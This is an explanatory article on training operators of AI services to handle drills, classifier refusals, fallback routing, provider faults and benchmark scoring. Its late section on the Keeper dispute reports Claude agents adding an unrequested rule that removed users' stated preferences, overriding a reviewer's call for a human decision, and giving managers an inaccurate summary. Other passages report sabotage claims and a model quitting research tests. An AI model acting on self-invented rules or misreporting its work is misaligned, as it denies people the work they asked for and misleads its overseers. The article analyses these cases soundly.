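Drills can give people the practice that reliable automation takes away, but predictable drills may teach them only how to pass the drill. *How prepared is your pilot to deal with an emergency?* (Human Factors and Ergonomics Society, 2015) describes an experiment on this by NASA research psychologist Steve Casner and two airline pilots, Richard Geven and Kent Williams. In a Boeing 747 simulator, 18 active 747 pilots all responded correctly to emergencies presented just as they had practised them. They then faced the same emergencies in situations that differed from their training, and frequently struggled or made critical errors.

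The society's account gives no error rates, but the contrast is useful because the same pilots took both tests and clearly knew the right responses. In a routine drill, pilots know which emergency is coming and when, so they never practise recognising it. Geven argues that people have to learn recognition too.

In an experiment published in 2018, Dutch researchers tested a remedy on 20 airline pilots, using a simulator of a light twin-propeller aircraft that was largely unfamiliar to them. Each pilot flew 14 short practice flights, about half an hour in total, with either an engine or a rudder failure. Ten pilots knew in advance which fault was coming and practised it repeatedly under nearly the same conditions. For the other ten, the researchers mixed up the faults and varied the timing, the wind and the side affected. They told these pilots only that something would go wrong, and named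 the fault after the first of every two flights.

During practice, the pilots with varied flights took longer to identify some of the faults, so an instructor judging by that session alone might have preferred predictable flights. Then all 20 pilots flew from a different airport in a crosswind, and the right engine lost much of its power during take-off. Later the rudder lost most of its effect. The pilots had practised each fault separately but never together, and nobody had taught them how to land with both.

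| Result of the surprise test | Predictable practice | Varied practice |
|---|---|---|
| Landed on the runway | 2 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Average throttle on the good engine when speed fell to 80 knots | 56% | 19% |
| Average time to name the engine fault | 20.5 seconds | 22.0 seconds |
| Pilots' rating of how easily they understood the faults, out of 5 | 3.1 | 4.0 |

The throttle setting matters because high power from one engine at low speed rolls the aircraft, and below about 80 knots the controls cannot stop the roll. Three pilots from the predictable group responded to the roll by adding power, which made it worse. Four in that group lost control completely.

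The varied group was no quicker to identify the engine fault, but those pilots seem to have better understood how it would affect the landing. A company that measured only how quickly its operators diagnosed faults would miss this kind of benefit.

The experiment was small, and because the test came soon after the practice, it doesn't show how long the benefit lasts. But the difference in landings is large enough that chance is unlikely to explain it. Operators of a language-model service could do the equivalent by practising handling refusals at different times, in different kinds of job, and with different first symptoms, such as an empty answer one week and a customer's complaint the next.

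### Teaching limits or teaching responsibility

Most driver training on assistance systems lists situations that the systems cannot handle. *Training to Support Appropriate Reliance on Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (DeGuzman, 2023) compared a video of this kind with one about the driver's responsibility. Both videos covered adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the car ahead, and lane-keeping assistance. The responsibility video used two example situations to explain that the systems only assist, so the driver must keep watching the road.

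In a first comparison, DeGuzman and Donmez (*Drivers don't need to learn all ADAS limitations*, 2022) had people watch one of the videos online and judge clips from a dashboard camera. The two groups did not differ in knowledge or in how they intended to rely on the systems. Both videos lowered trust in situations where the systems might not work. The video listing limitations also slightly lowered trust in situations where the systems would work, and two people who had never used such systems said they wouldn't use them.

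At a follow-up several weeks later, only three participants had encountered any of the limitations covered in the training, and only one of the three had anticipated one and taken over. Drivers tend to forget limitations they never encounter, so teaching them a long list may help little by the time a limitation matters.

DeGuzman then tested 40 drivers in a simulator, 14 with no training and 13 with each of the two videos. All the cars had a system that warned drivers who looked away from the road for too long, and the drivers had a second task that tempted them to look away. Each driver met eight potential collisions. The cruise control could brake in time in four of them, but the driver had to act in the other four. Signs of trouble appeared beforehand, such as a car in the next lane closing on a slow truck.

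Drivers who watched the responsibility video made fewer long glances at the second task and took control sooner. The limitations video brought no such benefit. *Training benefits driver behaviour while using automation with an attention monitoring system* (2024), the published version of the experiment, reports added benefits in the kinds of event the training had covered.

The groups were small. The drivers also met a potential collision about every three minutes, which gave them far more reason to stay alert than they would have on a real motorway. The result also depends on drivers being able to see hazards for themselves. A driver told to take responsibility can watch the road, but a developer given the same message needs a record of which model answered and whether the filter ran. Without that record, the training would mainly establish who is to blame when something goes wrong.

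A short briefing on what to check and when to step in may therefore work better for developers than a long list of a provider's exceptions, though this is an inference from driving. The full list still belongs in the inventory, where operators can consult it.

### Getting to know a layer that almost never acts

The US Air Force had to prepare pilots for a safety layer that many of them would never see activate. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, takes control of an F-16 fighter that is about to hit the ground, pulls it up and returns control to the pilot. It is meant for pilots who have become disoriented or have lost consciousness in a hard turn.

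Earlier systems only gave warnings, which are no help to an unconscious pilot. But pilots can switch Auto GCAS off, so they also had to be willing to leave it on. *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* (Lyons, Ho and colleagues, 2015) reports that the designers' first priority was to do no harm, followed by not interfering with the mission and then avoiding a collision.

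To keep unwanted activations rare, the developers measured how long the system could wait before acting. Pilots flew towards the ground in various conditions and pulled up when they reached the limit of their own comfort. They then rated their anxiety, so the developers could tell whether they had pulled up earlier or later than they intended. The developers used these flights to work out a *nuisance budget*, the time between the point when pilots would no longer object to an automatic recovery and the last moment when the hardest possible recovery would still clear the ground. For example, if pilots stopped objecting two seconds before that last moment, the system would have two seconds to act.

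Pilots can also see when the system is about to act, because two arrow-shaped marks on the display in front of them move together as a collision gets closer and meet just before it intervenes. The recovery is familiar because it is the wings-level pull-up that pilots learn in training.

Lyons and colleagues interviewed 15 test pilots, who trusted the system mainly because it avoided false alarms. They also mentioned its reliability in tests, the marks on the display and the familiar recovery. The developers had designed the system to prevent up to 98% of the kinds of accident in the historical record, and the test pilots had seen it work.

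Ordinary pilots rarely get that chance. Ho, Sadler and colleagues (2017) interviewed operational F-16 pilots over time for *A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust*, and a separate survey of 142 operational pilots linked their trust partly to what they had learned about the system. Some of that learning probably comes from stories of rescues. Wright-Patterson Air Force Base's *AFOSR study evaluates trust in autonomous systems* mentions the first F-16 the system was credited with saving, over Syria. *Automation saves another pilot*, from the private pilots' association AOPA, describes declassified cockpit footage of a later rescue. By then, the Air Force credited the system with saving four lives.

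These stories can make pilots trust the system too much because they include only its successes. Lyons and colleagues warn that pilots who expect the system to save them every time may fly more aggressively, and could use the marks on the display to judge how close to the ground they can go. Interviews about trust can't show whether pilots know which accidents the system wouldn't prevent.

A low rate of unwanted activations in one setting may not carry over to another. When researchers tested a version of ground-collision avoidance for general aviation, which covers most civil flying outside the airlines, more than 30% of flights included an unnecessary activation. The problem was worst around airports, where aircraft have to fly near the ground to take off and land.

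An AI provider could copy the preview by showing developers how close each request came to triggering a classifier, but that would reveal the threshold to attackers. Letting developers see the layer act in a test reveals less and gives them an experience something like the test pilots'.

### A fault drill for an AI service

A company can run such a test on its own service to find out whether its operators cope. The drill below covers three faults or activations. The right answers in the last two columns depend on the service, so the tester should write them down before the first session.

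| Event | How to produce it | Correct diagnosis | Good first action |
|---|---|---|---|
| A classifier refuses a request | Send the provider's documented test prompt | A safety layer acted and nothing has crashed | Check whether a fallback ran, then remove the refused turn |
| The fallback is unavailable | Replay a refusal that names another model to try | The request was refused and the substitute never ran | Send the request to the named model or pause the job |
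| The company's own filter is off | Disable it in the test environment | Answers or tool calls are going through unchecked | Stop the agent and restore the filter |

In September 2025, Anthropic's developer documentation included a long fixed string that triggered a refusal when sent as a prompt, which let testers produce a refusal without writing anything harmful. Anthropic's current page on refusals does not include such a string, so a tester should first check privately that the old one still works on the model in question. The string tests how the operator's software and staff handle a refusal, but not whether the classifier makes good decisions.

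The string may not work well for testing a successful fallback, because the substitute model receives the same request, including the string, and might refuse it too. A more dependable method is to have the test environment return a saved or constructed response with the fields that Anthropic documents for a fallback answer. The same method can simulate a fallback model at its rate limit without the traffic needed to reach the real limit.

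A session could then run as follows.

1. The tester sets up a copy of the service with no real customers and no tools that can affect outside systems. This matters most when the filter is off.
2. The company tells operators that some sessions this month will contain faults, but not which sessions or what the faults are.
3. Each operator does an hour of ordinary work on the usual dashboard. In some sessions the tester introduces one fault at a time the operator cannot predict, and in the others nothing goes wrong.
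4. The tester records the *detection time*, from the first affected response to the operator's first sign of noticing. The tester also records what the operator thinks has happened and what the operator does about it.
5. Afterwards the tester explains the fault, removes any test prompt from the conversation and confirms that the filter is back on.

Sessions without a fault show how often operators raise false alarms. They also stop operators from treating every session as a search for a planted fault, although a drill will always make them somewhat more alert than usual.

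Assessors should score an operator's diagnosis separately from the action taken. The captain in the MD-88 simulator intervened correctly while mistakenly believing that altitude capture had never armed. Similarly, an operator might restart a service and clear the fault by luck, then try another restart the next time, when it doesn't help.

Results should include the operators who never notice the fault. Suppose that 14 of 20 operators notice that the filter is off, after an average of six minutes, and the other six work for the rest of the hour without noticing. Reporting only the six-minute average would leave out the most important finding, that six operators never noticed. A better report would give the share who noticed within a limit set in advance, such as ten minutes.

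### How many operators to test

Even a perfect result can leave a lot of doubt if the company tests only a few people. Suppose that a proportion *p* of operators would fail the drill, and that each result is independent. The chance that nobody fails among *n* operators is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest failure rate that is still compatible with a perfect result, at 95% confidence, is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%:

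*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

For 20 operators, *p* is 13.9%, so all 20 could pass even if about one operator in seven would fail. It takes 59 operators to bring this limit below 5%. Dividing 3 by the number of operators gives a close estimate of the limit.

| Operators tested | Failures | Failure rate could be as high as |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 13.9% |
| 20 | 1 | 21.6% |
| 59 | 0 | 5.0% |
| 93 | 1 | 5.0% |
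| 299 | 0 | 1.0% |

A rule that allows no failures will also often fail good teams. If the true failure rate is 1%, a group of 59 has a 45% chance of at least one failure. If the company instead tests 93 operators and allows one failure, it can claim the same 5% limit, and a team with a 1% failure rate passes about 76% of the time. The company should choose the rule before the drill, because otherwise it will be tempted to add operators after the first failure until the numbers look acceptable.

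Many companies don't have 59 operators. Testing 5 people 12 times each is no substitute, because one person's results are not independent of each other and everyone would improve with practice. A small company can usefully test its whole staff to learn who copes on that day, but it should not present the result as a failure rate for future staff or faults. Relying on volunteers would also bias the result, because the people most willing to take a drill are probably the most confident.

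Even a small team can learn a lot from one failure. If the first three operators all miss the disabled filter, the company should fix the dashboard before testing anyone else.

### Faults that nobody rehearsed

The 5% limit applies only to the fault that the operators met. If the tester splits 60 operators across three faults, 20 to each, and all of them pass, the limit for each fault is 13.9%. The test gives no limit for a fourth fault that none of them met, however many operators pass.

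According to the Flight Safety Foundation, airline pilots routinely practise engine failures, fires and loss of cabin pressure, but the critical events in accident data have tended to be highly unusual ones. This is partly because crews who practise an emergency are less likely to crash when it happens. As a result, drills provide the least evidence about how crews will cope with the faults that remain.

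The Dutch experiment included a test of this kind, using a fault that neither group had practised. Before the engine-and-rudder flight, all 20 pilots completed a flight in which the airspeed display gradually began to read too low. The pilots with varied practice identified the fault after 118 seconds on average and the others after 136, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Varied practice prepared pilots for a new combination of faults they knew, but there was no clear sign that it helped with an unrelated fault. The researchers left open whether people can learn general skills for entirely new problems.

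A tester can get some evidence of how operators handle a surprise fault by keeping one fault out of every briefing and rehearsal and using it only in the final session. For example, the service might send every request to the weaker model without a refusal or a marker. Few operators may diagnose that within an hour, so it is fairer to test whether they notice that something is wrong, stop relying on the answers and save the records that someone else will need. A fault can surprise each operator only once, and operators talk to each other, so the tester needs a new one for each round.

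## Telling a safety fallback from a malfunction in service

Unlike a tester running a drill, an operator in service has to find out what has gone wrong, usually starting from a poor answer or a job that has slowed down. A safety layer may have acted, a server may have a fault, or the provider may have made an unannounced change. The model may also have done badly because its answers vary from one run to the next.

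Each cause needs a different response. A developer can reword a request that triggered a classifier, but rewording won't fix a broken server. A fault report won't restore access that the provider restricted on purpose. If the cause is ordinary variation, running the job again may be enough.

### The order of checks

The operator should save the full response first, with its time and request number, and then work down this list.

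| Check | Where to look | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Which model answered? | The model field and any attempt record, read after the answer has ended | A fallback or a routing error |
| Did a safety layer act or fail to run? | The stop reason, error code and filter notes | A refusal, a suspension or an unfiltered answer |
| Did the operator's own system change? | Recent releases, prompts, settings and filters | A fault the operator can fix |
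| Did the provider change or break something? | Status page, change notices, other users' reports, the same prompts on another cloud platform | An outage, a fault or a new setting |
| Is the result within the normal range? | Repeated runs of fixed tasks with known past scores | Ordinary variation or a real decline |

The first step is to identify which model responded, because this takes a minute and can confirm a switch. Rerunning the job first, as many people would, can make the cause harder to identify. With sticky routing, a retry in the same conversation may go straight to the substitute model. A retry in a new conversation may go to the original model and succeed, so the operator never learns what went wrong.

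### What one log field is worth

An example with invented numbers shows how much the operator gains from the first check. Suppose a company makes 1,000 runs. Five have a fallback, 20 have a software fault and 975 have neither. Results are poor in 80% of the fallback runs, 80% of the fault runs and 5% of the rest.

| What the run met | Runs | Expected poor results | Share of poor results |
|---|---|---|---|
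| A fallback | 5 | 4 | 5.8% |
| A fault | 20 | 16 | 23.3% |
| Neither | 975 | 48.75 | 70.9% |
| Total | 1,000 | 68.75 | 100% |

An operator who sees one poor result and knows nothing else should therefore put the chance of a fallback at

(5 × 0.8) ÷ (5 × 0.8 + 20 × 0.8 + 975 × 0.05) = 4 ÷ 68.75 ≈ 6%.

If the safety layer acts silently, the operator can only estimate a 6% chance that a given poor result involved a fallback. A reliable log field for fallbacks changes that to 100% or zero. Even when the log confirms a fallback, about one in 16 of those poor results would probably have been poor anyway, because 5% of ordinary runs are.

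Running the job again helps an operator judge whether something is wrong, but not whether the cause is a fault or a fallback. Suppose that a fault or fallback would persist into the second run, while ordinary bad luck would not. If the second result is also poor, the chance of ordinary variation drops from 71% to 13%, while the chance of a fault rises to 69% and the chance of a fallback to 17%. A fault is still four times as likely as a fallback, as it was before the rerun, and more reruns would not change that ratio. Reruns also mislead if the task is too hard for the model, so the rerun should use a task the model normally handles.

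### The rerouting of GPT-5.3-Codex

In February 2026, users of OpenAI's coding tool Codex read their logs to determine which model had answered. In a Hacker News post, *GPT-5.3-Codex being silently routed to GPT-5.2?* (2026), one subscriber reported working since the morning when the model suddenly became much slower and felt different. The subscriber turned on detailed logging and found a record from 12 February that listed a December 2025 version of GPT-5.2 as the model that had answered. The record gave the status as "completed", with no error.

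OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* explains why such switches happened. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model OpenAI treated as having High cybersecurity capability. Automated classifiers looked for signs of suspicious cyber activity and sent high-risk traffic to GPT-5.2, which was less capable in that area. API request logs showed which model had answered. But when OpenAI wrote the page, only the latest alpha version of its command-line tool notified users of the switch. OpenAI said its other clients would do so within days.

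OpenAI expected the rerouting to affect "a very small portion of traffic" and gave no number. A flagged user would have learned little even from an exact figure, because many of the checks applied to whole accounts. OpenAI planned to move to checks on individual requests in most cases.

Users also could not tell from the logs whether a switch was justified. OpenAI said its classifiers might occasionally flag legitimate work, including work unrelated to cybersecurity, and asked users to report mistakes. It said affected users could regain access to GPT-5.3-Codex by joining its verified-access programme. The Hacker News subscriber later reported that the rerouting had returned despite verification. The cause could have been a delay in updating the account, a fault in the flagging system or a restriction that verification did not lift. The model field is the same in all three cases, so the user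 needs a reason code or an answer from OpenAI to tell which one applies.

### Anthropic's misrouted requests in 2025

Requests can also go to the wrong place for reasons unrelated to safety. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three faults that made Claude's answers worse in August and September of that year.

| Fault | Began | Anthropic's first fix | What users could see |
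|---|---|---|---|
| Some requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers set up for much longer inputs | 5 August | 4 September | Worse answers |
| A wrong setting on some servers disrupted the choice of words | 25 August | 2 September | Thai or Chinese characters in English answers, or obvious errors in code |
| A new release exposed a fault in the software that prepares the model to run on Google's chips | 25 August | 4 September | Errors that could come and go with the same prompt |

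The misrouting initially affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic spread work across its servers unintentionally sent more requests to the wrong servers. In the worst hour, on 31 August, the fault affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests. About 30% of the Claude Code users who made requests during the period had at least one message sent to the wrong type of server.

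A misrouting rate of 0.8% can affect 30% of users because each user sends many requests. If the rate were constant and requests were independent, someone who sent 45 requests would have a 30% chance of at least one misrouted message. Heavy users probably sent far more than 45, which suggests that misrouted requests were concentrated among fewer people than they would have been by chance. Anthropic explains that after one request reached the wrong server, follow-ups were likely to go there too.

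Checking which model answered would probably not have exposed the fault, because the misrouted requests went to differently configured servers for the same model. A correct model name rules out a switch to another model, but not a fault at the provider. Comparing platforms would have been more useful. Misrouting peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's Bedrock and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's Vertex AI, and the other two faults affected neither service. A developer whose prompts did well on Vertex AI and badly on Anthropic's own API would have had reason to suspect Anthropic's servers.

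Anthropic itself needed weeks to find the causes. Its tests did not detect the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy rules limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not submitted as feedback. The three faults also produced different symptoms at different rates on different platforms, so the complaints did not point to a single cause. When complaints rose sharply on 29 August, the company did not immediately connect them to that day's routine change.

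Anthropic said that it never lowers quality because of demand, the time of day or server load. Customers cannot confirm this directly, but the faults show that an accident could easily look like deliberate rationing. Users' reports of specific changes helped Anthropic isolate the problems, so a saved, timestamped response is worth sending even when the operator cannot explain it.

### Changes to prompts and filters

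A deliberate change by the provider can be harder to detect than a fault because nothing has broken. InfoQ (2026) describes such a change to Claude Code's *system prompt*, the standing instructions the model receives with each user's request. On 16 April 2026, Anthropic added length limits, including an instruction to keep final responses to 100 words or fewer. Weeks of internal testing had found no decline in quality. Broader tests later found a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic removed the limits on 20 April.

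Few customers could have measured a drop that small. If a model normally completes 80% of a company's test tasks, the company would need about 2,900 independent runs before the change and the same number after it to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 77% at the usual threshold for statistical significance. An operator who thinks the model has got worse this week could be right but unable to prove it from a few dozen jobs.

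Changes in a filter's strictness are easier to detect because they affect particular kinds of request. OpenAI wrote in February that it was still calibrating its policies and classifiers, so a request that went through on Monday could be rerouted on Friday even if the customer's code hadn't changed. A colleague can also cause such a change by adjusting the company's own filter settings.

An operator can watch for changes to a safety filter by regularly running a fixed set of harmless prompts close to the kinds of work it restricts. Suppose the filter normally blocks four prompts out of 200, then one day blocks the same four and ten more. If the changes were random, each would be about as likely to go from blocked to allowed as from allowed to blocked, and all ten would go the same way only about one time in 500. The result is therefore strong evidence that someone has changed the filter.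 The test costs very little to repeat each day, but an operator whose provider may suspend accounts for suspicious traffic should ask the provider first.

A notice from the provider would save the operator this detective work. A useful one would include:

- the safety layer, the models and the categories of request affected
- the time the change takes effect on each platform and in each client
- the expected change in how many harmless requests the layer blocks
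- the fields, codes or substitute model that mark an affected reply
- a harmless way to test the new behaviour
- where to report false positives, and whether the customer can keep the old setting

For example, a provider could write: "From 09:00 UTC on 3 March, our cybersecurity classifier will decline more requests about testing login systems. In our tests, refusals of harmless security requests rose from 1.0% to 1.6%." An attacker learns little from this notice because it doesn't include the classifier's threshold. A provider that tightens a filter during an attack may have to publish the notice afterwards, but a late notice still helps operators explain earlier failures.

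### The sabotage claims of November 2026

In late November 2026, developers began to claim that Claude was deliberately damaging their work, especially in machine learning. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Denies Claims That Claude is Trained To Sabotage Work* (2026) quotes startup founder Pietro Schirano as saying that Claude models used for AI research would "try to sabotage the work at every stage". The suspicion had some basis because Fable 5 had launched in June with an invisible safeguard against some AI development.

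The most detailed evidence came from Keeper, a matchmaking company. According to Mint's *Anthropic reacts as Claude accused of altering AI matchmaking startup's code*, Keeper's chief executive, Jake Kozloski, had Google's Gemini 4 Neon model audit the company's code. He said the audit found that Claude had added rules to ignore members' stated preferences about skin tone and had sabotaged a model that estimates IQ. He published a code change that listed Claude Opus 5.5 as co-author, and a test in which a preference for "light skin and blue eyes" disappeared, including the eye colour.

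Freedom Bunker (2026), in an article reposted from ZeroHedge, gives the fullest timeline. An engineer at Keeper compiled it from Claude's work logs, company messages and the code's history, and Neon summarised it. On 20 October, the head of machine learning told Claude to keep every preference about looks unless it reduced accuracy. Claude's helper agents then marked ethnicity, and later skin tone, as protected. On 22 October, Claude told the engineer that skin-tone preferences would stay. Hours later, a review agent concluded that a person should decide, but the agent fixing the code removed the skin-tone preferences anyway. In November, Claude drafted a message telling the head of machine learning that every preference was in use. Keeper says about 6.5% of the members who had described the looks they wanted lost those preferences completely.

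Whether the change was silent is in dispute. A commentator known as Crémieux, whom Kozloski had invited to check the logs, pointed out that Claude had told the engineer "the fix drops those preferences". A one-line note also accompanied the code for review. Kozloski replied that no person had read every line, because the company ships about a million lines a week. The information was available to anyone who looked, as the letters "DR" were on the Royal Majesty.

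Edwin Arbus of Anthropic's communications team answered that "Claude has not been trained to sabotage work". He attributed some of the reports to "overcaution", in which Claude sticks too rigidly to rules it made for itself during long tasks. He said several models do this, including Opus 5.5, and that users can ask Claude to review and remove such rules.

| Question | What the published material supports | What remains open |
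|---|---|---|
| Did Claude add a rule that Keeper had not requested? | Yes, according to the timeline and the code change | Keeper chose and redacted the exhibits |
| Did Claude hide it? | A summary for managers omitted skin tone, and a later draft was wrong | Claude had also told the engineer about the change |
| Did a fallback cause it? | Nothing published points to one | The exhibits may not include every response's model field |
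| Did Anthropic train Claude to do it? | No direct evidence | A record of actions cannot establish the purpose of training |
| Did Claude sabotage the IQ model? | Kozloski had released no logs on this | Almost everything |

The Keeper material fits overcaution reasonably well, since the agents applied a rule about protected traits that a cautious programmer might have invented. It is much weaker evidence of a campaign against AI research, because dropping someone's preference for blue eyes would not slow down a rival laboratory. The distinction hardly matters to Keeper's members, but it determines how an engineer should fix the problem, because using a different route to the model or applying for verified access would not remove a bad rule from the company's own code.

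Other claims have problems with their comparisons or their prompts. Astropulse, an artist who makes image models, showed a model built with Claude still producing broken pictures after 24,000 training steps, while one built with Neon was producing clean ones after 4,000. Arbus said that the Neon session had started "on top of Claude", so Neon may have benefited from work already done. Another developer had Neon audit 413 Claude code changes, and it classed 142 as "security theater", but the prompt had asked it to find unnecessary guardrails. Kozloski had also specifically asked Neon whether Claude had sabotaged the code. An auditor with instructions like these will probably find something in any large codebase.

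A model's confession is no better as evidence. One user pressed Claude about Keeper until it called the episode sabotage, while saying it could not confirm or rule out a motive. Claude was commenting on a news story and had no record of what another copy had computed in October.

Research can also stall for more ordinary reasons. *Anthropic Denies Claude Sabotages Work* (Kowalski, 2026) reports that, according to Anthropic's system card, Mythos 5.2 quit without running an experiment in 63% of research tests. To a user, a model that gives up early could look much like one that is holding back. The limits on AI development that Anthropic reportedly trained into Fable 5.2 could also stall research, but Keeper's published code change came from Opus 5.5.

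A fairer audit would cover code written by several companies' models, with the models' names removed, and use a neutral question, such as where the code departs from its instructions. People would check a sample of the findings. If Claude departed from instructions more often than the other models in machine-learning work but not in other programming, Anthropic would need to explain why.

### Scores "with fallback"

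Guillaume Verdon, a technology founder, asked Anthropic for independent benchmarks showing that Claude does not sabotage machine-learning research. Anyone who runs such a benchmark has to decide how to count answers from a fallback model. Some benchmark tables list a model "with fallback", which means the score belongs to a combination of models.

Suppose a benchmark has 500 tasks, and a classifier diverts 50 of them from the main model to a substitute. The main model completes 360 of the other 450, and the substitute completes 25 of the 50. Three scores are defensible: 80% for the main model on the tasks it attempted, 77% for the whole system, and 72% if every diverted task counts as a failure.

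| Treatment of the 50 declined tasks | Score |
|---|---|
| Use the substitute's answers | 385 of 500, or 77% |
| Count them as failures | 360 of 500, or 72% |
| Leave them out | 360 of 450, or 80% |

A rival that scores 75% with no classifier beats this model under one treatment and loses under the other two. Scores can also change when neither model has. If the provider tightened the classifier so that it declined 100 tasks, and both models kept the same success rates, the score with fallback would fall from 77% to 74%, and a reader would naturally conclude that the model had got worse.

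The score with fallback is the best estimate of the performance a customer with fallback turned on will get, but only if the customer's work triggers the classifier as often as the benchmark does. If publishers reported the share of tasks declined and each model's score on the tasks it answered, customers could make their own estimates. These separate scores are essential in a test for sabotage, because a weak answer from the substitute model is not evidence that the main model held back.
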